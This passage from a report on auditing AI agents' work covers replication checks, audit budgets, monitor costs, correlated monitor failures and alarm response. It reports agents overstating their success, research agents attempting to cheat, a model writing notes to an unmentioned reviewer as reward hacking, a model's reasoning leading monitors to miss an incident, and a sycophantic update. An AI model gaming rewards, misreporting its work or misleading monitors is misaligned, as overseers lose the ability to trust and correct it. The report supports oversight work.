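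The agents also judged their own success unreliably. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the grader confirmed 73. The model MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the grader confirmed 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader confirmed 27. The company should therefore compare the original and reproduced numbers itself instead of asking the second agent whether they match.

Older scores can understate what agents can do now. CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun published code, contains 270 tasks from 90 papers, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). The best agent solved 19% of its hardest level in 2024, and a later one reached 51.1%. Salunkhe and colleagues now describe the benchmark as effectively saturated. On REPRO-Bench, in which agents judge whether a social science paper holds up, *PaperRepro* has beaten an earlier best score of 36.6%. On PaperBench, in which agents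 rebuild machine-learning papers without the code, the often-cited top score is 27%, compared with 41% for human experts. That score dates from 2025, so it doesn't show the limits of current agents.

The higher the second agent's success rate, the more likely a mismatch means the original result is wrong. Suppose a result has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a second attempt never matches a wrong result. If the second agent matches 93.4% of right results, a mismatch raises the chance that the original is wrong to 44%. If it matches only 41%, a mismatch raises that chance to 8%, and experts would spend most of their time finding the second agent's mistakes.

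Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers, while independent teams got conflicting results on 242. A company that had used only one team for each of those 242 papers would have missed the conflict.

### How large a difference should count

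Two sound attempts can give different numbers because of random settings, rounding or different hardware. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision, because rounding had made sound programs appear to fail in an earlier experiment. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully but missed the target. The researchers couldn't tell agent errors from ordinary variation, because nobody had repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines.

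Agents add variation of their own. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. Between runs of the same agent, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A company that used this limit to flag disagreements would therefore flag at least a quarter of comparisons even when the same agent did the same task twice.

The company can set a better limit by repeating a few typical tasks and measuring how much the results vary. Suppose its agents train a model to forecast demand, and the model's accuracy varies between sound runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points.

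| Difference that counts as a disagreement | False disagreements per 100 sound results |
|---|---|
| More than 1 point | 16 |
| More than 1.4 points | 5 |
| More than 2 points | 0.5 |

Three real errors are expected to surface in 100 results, so even the 1.4-point limit would produce more false disagreements than real ones. The 2-point limit avoids this but would miss most errors that shift the accuracy by only one point. Averaging four runs of each attempt halves the random variation, so a 1-point limit would give only 0.5 false disagreements per 100. To save money, the company can start with one run of each attempt and add more only where those two runs differ by more than a point.

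The company needs enough runs to estimate the spread reliably. With five runs, the true spread could be almost three times the estimate. With 20, it is unlikely to be more than 1.5 times the estimate.

Repeated runs can also differ because the agent made different choices, such as using another dataset or reading cents as dollars. The company should decide which choice is right, add it to the instructions, and measure the spread again. It shouldn't widen its limit to cover these differences, because almost any error would then fall within the limit.

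## Dividing an audit budget and responding to an alarm

No company can afford to run every method at full scale. The table compares the methods using figures from the earlier sections. Most sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the stated change.

| Method | What it detects | Change it can show in the example | Delay | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read a random sample | More defects in ordinary work | Defect rate rises from 2% to 3% | 7 weeks at 200 reads a week | $70,000 | Defects that leave no sign in the trace |
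| A model reads, experts check its flags | More defects in ordinary work | Defect rate rises from 2% to 3% | Time to read 1,760 traces | Nearly $8,000 | The model starts to miss more defects |
| CUSUM chart of weekly expert reads | A lasting rise that began at an unknown time | Defect rate rises from 2% to 3% | 13 weeks on average | $10,000 a week | Slow drift, if the baseline moves with it |
| Search across records | Faults that show only when traces are compared | One pair of conflicting approvals, but no rate | One search | $10,000 to describe a week's traces | An unknown number of missed cases |
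| Chart of reverts | More faults bad enough to undo | 20 a week rises to 30 | About 3 weeks | Almost nothing | Staff patch faults instead of reverting them |
| Mutation testing | Weaker tests | Score falls from 80% to 75% | Time to test 420 mutants | 14 hours of computing | A mutant that crashes counts as caught |
| Old and new graders mark the same answers | A stricter or more lenient grader | Pass rate shifts by 5 points | Time to mark 470 answers twice | $940 | Mistakes that both graders make |
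| Canary tasks | Worse results on tasks with known answers | Pass rate falls from 90% to 85% | 5 weeks at 50 a week | $2,500, plus writing the tasks | Kinds of work the canaries leave out |
| Planted defects | A reviewer who misses more | Sensitivity falls from 80% to 53% | Time to read 20 traces | $20 with the model reviewer | Kinds of defect that nobody planted |
| Results redone independently | Wrong results behind sound-looking traces | Defect rate rises from 2% to 3%, if attempts share 40% of errors | Time to redo 2,350 tasks | $23,500, plus settling disagreements | Errors that both attempts make |

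Many of the delays depend on how fast the company spends its audit budget. Its agents produce 10,000 traces a week, so it could read 1,760 of them within days if it paid for all the reading at once.

### Dividing $10,000 a month

Suppose the company has $10,000 a month for auditing. In a two-stage read, a model reads a trace for $1 and, if it flags the trace, an expert reads it for $50. The model flags 6.5% of traces, so a two-stage read costs $4.25 on average. The company spends $6,000 on about 1,410 of these reads and $1,000 on 100 canary runs. It spends the remaining $3,000 on redoing 50 results, paying $10 for an agent to redo each one and $50 for an expert to compare it with the original.

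At that pace, the company needs a little over five weeks to collect the 1,760 reads needed to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. This assumes a single test on reads made after the rise. In practice the company doesn't know when a rise will begin, so it would chart the confirmed defects every week. A CUSUM chart with the cautious limit used earlier would take about ten weeks on average to detect the rise, and the agents would produce about 1,000 extra defects in that time.

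The canaries and the redone results are too few to measure such a small rise. At 100 canaries a month, the company would need two and a half months to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 85%. At 50 a month, it would need almost four years to redo 2,350 results.

Canaries and repeated tasks can find faults that reading misses. If one update makes the agents worse and also makes the reviewing model miss more defects, the confirmed defect rate may not change. The canaries could still show the decline, because they are graded by automatic tests that the update doesn't affect. Repeating a task can expose an error like the one in the reminder analysis, whose trace looked sound to an expert. If 5% of results are wrong and the second attempt repeats 40% of those errors, 50 repeats a month have a 78% chance of exposing at least one error.

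The $1,000 doesn't cover writing the canaries. Replacing 25 of 100 canaries each month, at $200 each, would cost $5,000, half the audit budget. The company would have to replace them more slowly or pay for the writing from its ordinary testing budget.

The right split also depends on what a single error costs and how much time the experts have.

| Situation | Reads | Canaries | Results redone | Expert checks a month | Time to collect enough reads |
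|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1,410 two-stage ($6,000) | 100 ($1,000) | 50 ($3,000) | About 140 | 5 weeks |
| Single errors cost more | 705 two-stage ($3,000) | 100 ($1,000) | 100 ($6,000) | About 145 | 11 weeks |
| Expert time is scarce | 6,900 by the model alone ($6,900) | 200 ($2,000) | 60 ($1,100) | About 10 | 4 weeks |

If one wrong result can do serious damage, the company should redo more of the results that later work depends on, before anyone uses them, and accept that it will take longer to notice changes in the average. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests deciding where agents need closer checks by considering the stakes of their actions, how easily someone can undo them, and how much freedom the agents have. By these standards, an agent that transfers money needs more checking than one that summarises meetings.

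The plan for when experts are scarce uses a program to compare the redone results and sends only the mismatches to a person. In theory, it is also the fastest plan. But no expert confirms the model's flags, so a rise in the model's false-positive rate from 5% to 5.8% would look the same as the drift.

### What monitoring costs in practice

The company's price is a flat $1 per model read, but the actual cost varies widely. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the main costs of a model monitor are the tokens it reads and writes, and token prices vary about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. Reading usually costs more than writing because monitors read many more tokens than they write. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens for every step an agent took, and about 90% of them were input. At that rate, monitoring a run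 of 50 steps takes around 200,000 tokens.

Auditors can save money by giving the model less to read. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) shortened its log text by about 80% by keeping only timestamps and messages. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used simple rules to select which actions a model inspected. This took 69% fewer tokens than inspecting every action, but detected 72.8% of unsafe runs instead of 81.5%. It also halved the share of safe runs flagged by mistake, from 11.8% to 5.9%. The test covered only 149 runs, more than half of them unsafe, so the rates in ordinary work could differ. For the invented company, fewer false alarms would save more than fewer tokens, because expert checks make up $3.25 of the $4.25 it pays per read.

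Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every model call and reasoning step becomes impractical for a large business such as a bank, though they give no cost figure. They recommend detailed logs and heavy monitoring only where the stakes are high. As an example of the savings, they cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations, which once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on suspicious traffic.

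In a report co-written by Srikumar, Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents in real time can cost about as much as running them. The company's audit is far cheaper because it samples finished work. If each task costs $10 to run, the audit budget of $10,000 a month is about 2% of what the company spends on its agents.

An audit can run out of reviewers' time before it runs out of money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a person had to rule on every flag raised by automatic checks on the company's training environments. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also says that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

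In a separate project, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of its automated research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to appear in the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, so OpenAI began monitoring each run as a whole. This can expose a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps, but OpenAI still evaluates each run separately. Neither this post nor Anthropic's August post gives a defect rate for ordinary agent work, so outsiders can't tell whether either company would notice a rise from 2% to 3%.

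### Why detection probabilities don't simply multiply

Suppose two methods each have an 80% chance of detecting a drift. A manager might calculate that the chance of both missing it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This is right only if the methods fail independently. If each misses with probability *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

The chance that both methods miss is 13% with a correlation of 0.56 and 20% with a correlation of 1, at which point the second method adds nothing.

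A correlation of 0.56 is realistic for model reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent judges, the researchers used the formula

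effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For three judges, this gives an effective number of about 1.4. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three frontier models alone had the most accurate majority vote on that test, because weaker judges make more errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings, but the gap is large enough to make a panel's unanimous agreement weak proof that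 its answer is right.

Methods that read the same traces can also fail together, because they all miss work that nobody logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off a safeguard on contractors' conversations and also stopped the system logging flagged traffic. Staff who searched the usual log for failures of the safeguard would have found none.

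Even complete records contain the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead several reviewers in the same way. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed one incident because they accepted its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation.

A shared definition of a defect causes the same problem. If the company's definition leaves out code that returns an empty value where it should report an error, the experts and the model reviewer will pass such code, and nobody will write a canary for it. Adding more methods based on the same definition won't catch it.

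Without a measured correlation, the company can safely claim only that the combination detects the drift at least as often as the best single method, which is 80% of the time here. It could measure the combination directly by giving a small part of its work to an older, weaker model for a few weeks, without telling the auditors, and recording which methods detect the change.

### From an alarm to a decision

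When a chart raises an alarm, the company should first check whether the measurement itself has changed, because that is the cheapest explanation to test. Staff can test the reviewer on 20 planted defects for $20 and look for recent changes to its model, its prompt or the logs. They should also check whether the reviewer has improved, since a reviewer that misses fewer defects gives experts more to confirm.

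Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, show how much expert time a faulty measurement can waste. They ran a document-auditing system 220 times on invented company records, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. Simple severity rules reduced these to 243 for people to investigate, but 220 of those arose because the test simulator had wrongly counted hidden files as documents. Investigating the same false alarm 220 times, at $50 each, would have cost the invented company $11,000. Experts could avoid this by grouping identical findings and investigating one from each group first.

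The same test shows why a company should repair large, known faults before looking for small ones. Boston and colleagues planted an error in 100 sets of records, but the monitors' findings looked the same with and without the errors because a bigger fault affected every run.

Next, staff check the task mix by comparing the number of defects with the number they should expect from that week's work.

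If neither check explains the alarm, the company should draw a larger sample of fresh traces. The traces that triggered the alarm may include an unlucky run of defects, so counting them again could exaggerate the problem. A sample of 1,760 two-stage reads costs nearly $8,000. The monthly plan leaves no money for this, so the company needs a separate reserve. If the suspected fault could do serious harm, the company should restrict the agents while it waits for the results.

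To find where the defects come from, staff can compare rates by team, model version, type of task and tool. Some group will look bad by chance, so they should check any group that looks bad with new reads. In the earlier example, one team's defect rate had jumped from 2% to 22%. Thirty expert reads are usually enough to distinguish those rates, since on average they would find fewer than one defect at the old rate and six or seven at the new one.

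A first estimate of when the trouble began is the point where the CUSUM total last rose above zero. The company can refine this estimate with stored traces. If a sudden jump happened at some point in the last 16 weeks, staff read 30 of the team's traces from the middle of that period to see which half contains the jump, then repeat the process on that half. Four such samples identify the week and cost $6,000. A gradual rise has no single starting week, so the company should choose a date early enough that it can trust the work done before then.

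Even a careful estimate of when a problem began can be too late. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July 2026 and found incidents going back to April. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised the company because the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and the review began only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. While collecting files for METR, Anthropic later noticed that its first scan had missed some transcripts, including one or more that contained an incident from January. The company in the example should therefore check that its list of traces is complete before it trusts a date.

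After that, staff re-examine the work done since the last date they trust. If that date is five weeks ago, two-stage reads of all 50,000 tasks would cost about $230,000. If the fault is confined to one team, reading its 2,500 tasks would cost about $29,000 and find roughly 440 of the 550 defects. Staff would then need to look for later work that used the faulty code or results.

Finally, the company chooses whether to restrict the agents, return to an earlier version or accept the higher rate. Restricting them might mean keeping them off payment code until someone fixes the cause. Accepting the higher rate can be reasonable if the new model saves far more work than the extra defects create, but the company should then measure a new baseline and approve it in writing.

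During a training run in February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic staff took this as a sign of reward hacking. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that didn't yet write such notes. In the April freeze, Anthropic required every repaired environment to be certified again before another training run could use it.

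OpenAI suspended internal access to a long-running model in 2026 after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It turned the failures into new evaluations, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access. The replay is useful evidence that the repair worked, but OpenAI published no detection rate and notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action.

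### Deciding the response in advance

Staff who have already adopted a new model have reasons to explain an alarm away. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The company can reduce this temptation by writing down its thresholds and responses before it sees any results. For example, a named engineer might have two days to check the measurement and the task mix. If 1,760 new two-stage reads then yield 37 or more confirmed defects (the same limit as for 1,400 expert reads), the company would return to the previous model unless a manager outside the team signed an exception.

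A written rule should also cover non-numerical warnings. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user tests, and later called this the wrong decision.

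The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's user tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win users' approval would probably do well when other users rated it. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when assessed alone.

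OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user tests look good. It doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases this policy would delay. The invented company could adopt a milder rule that delays a release when any two testers raise a concern, until someone has measured the behaviour they describe. For a complaint about flattery, experts could compare 100 pairs of answers from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each answer.
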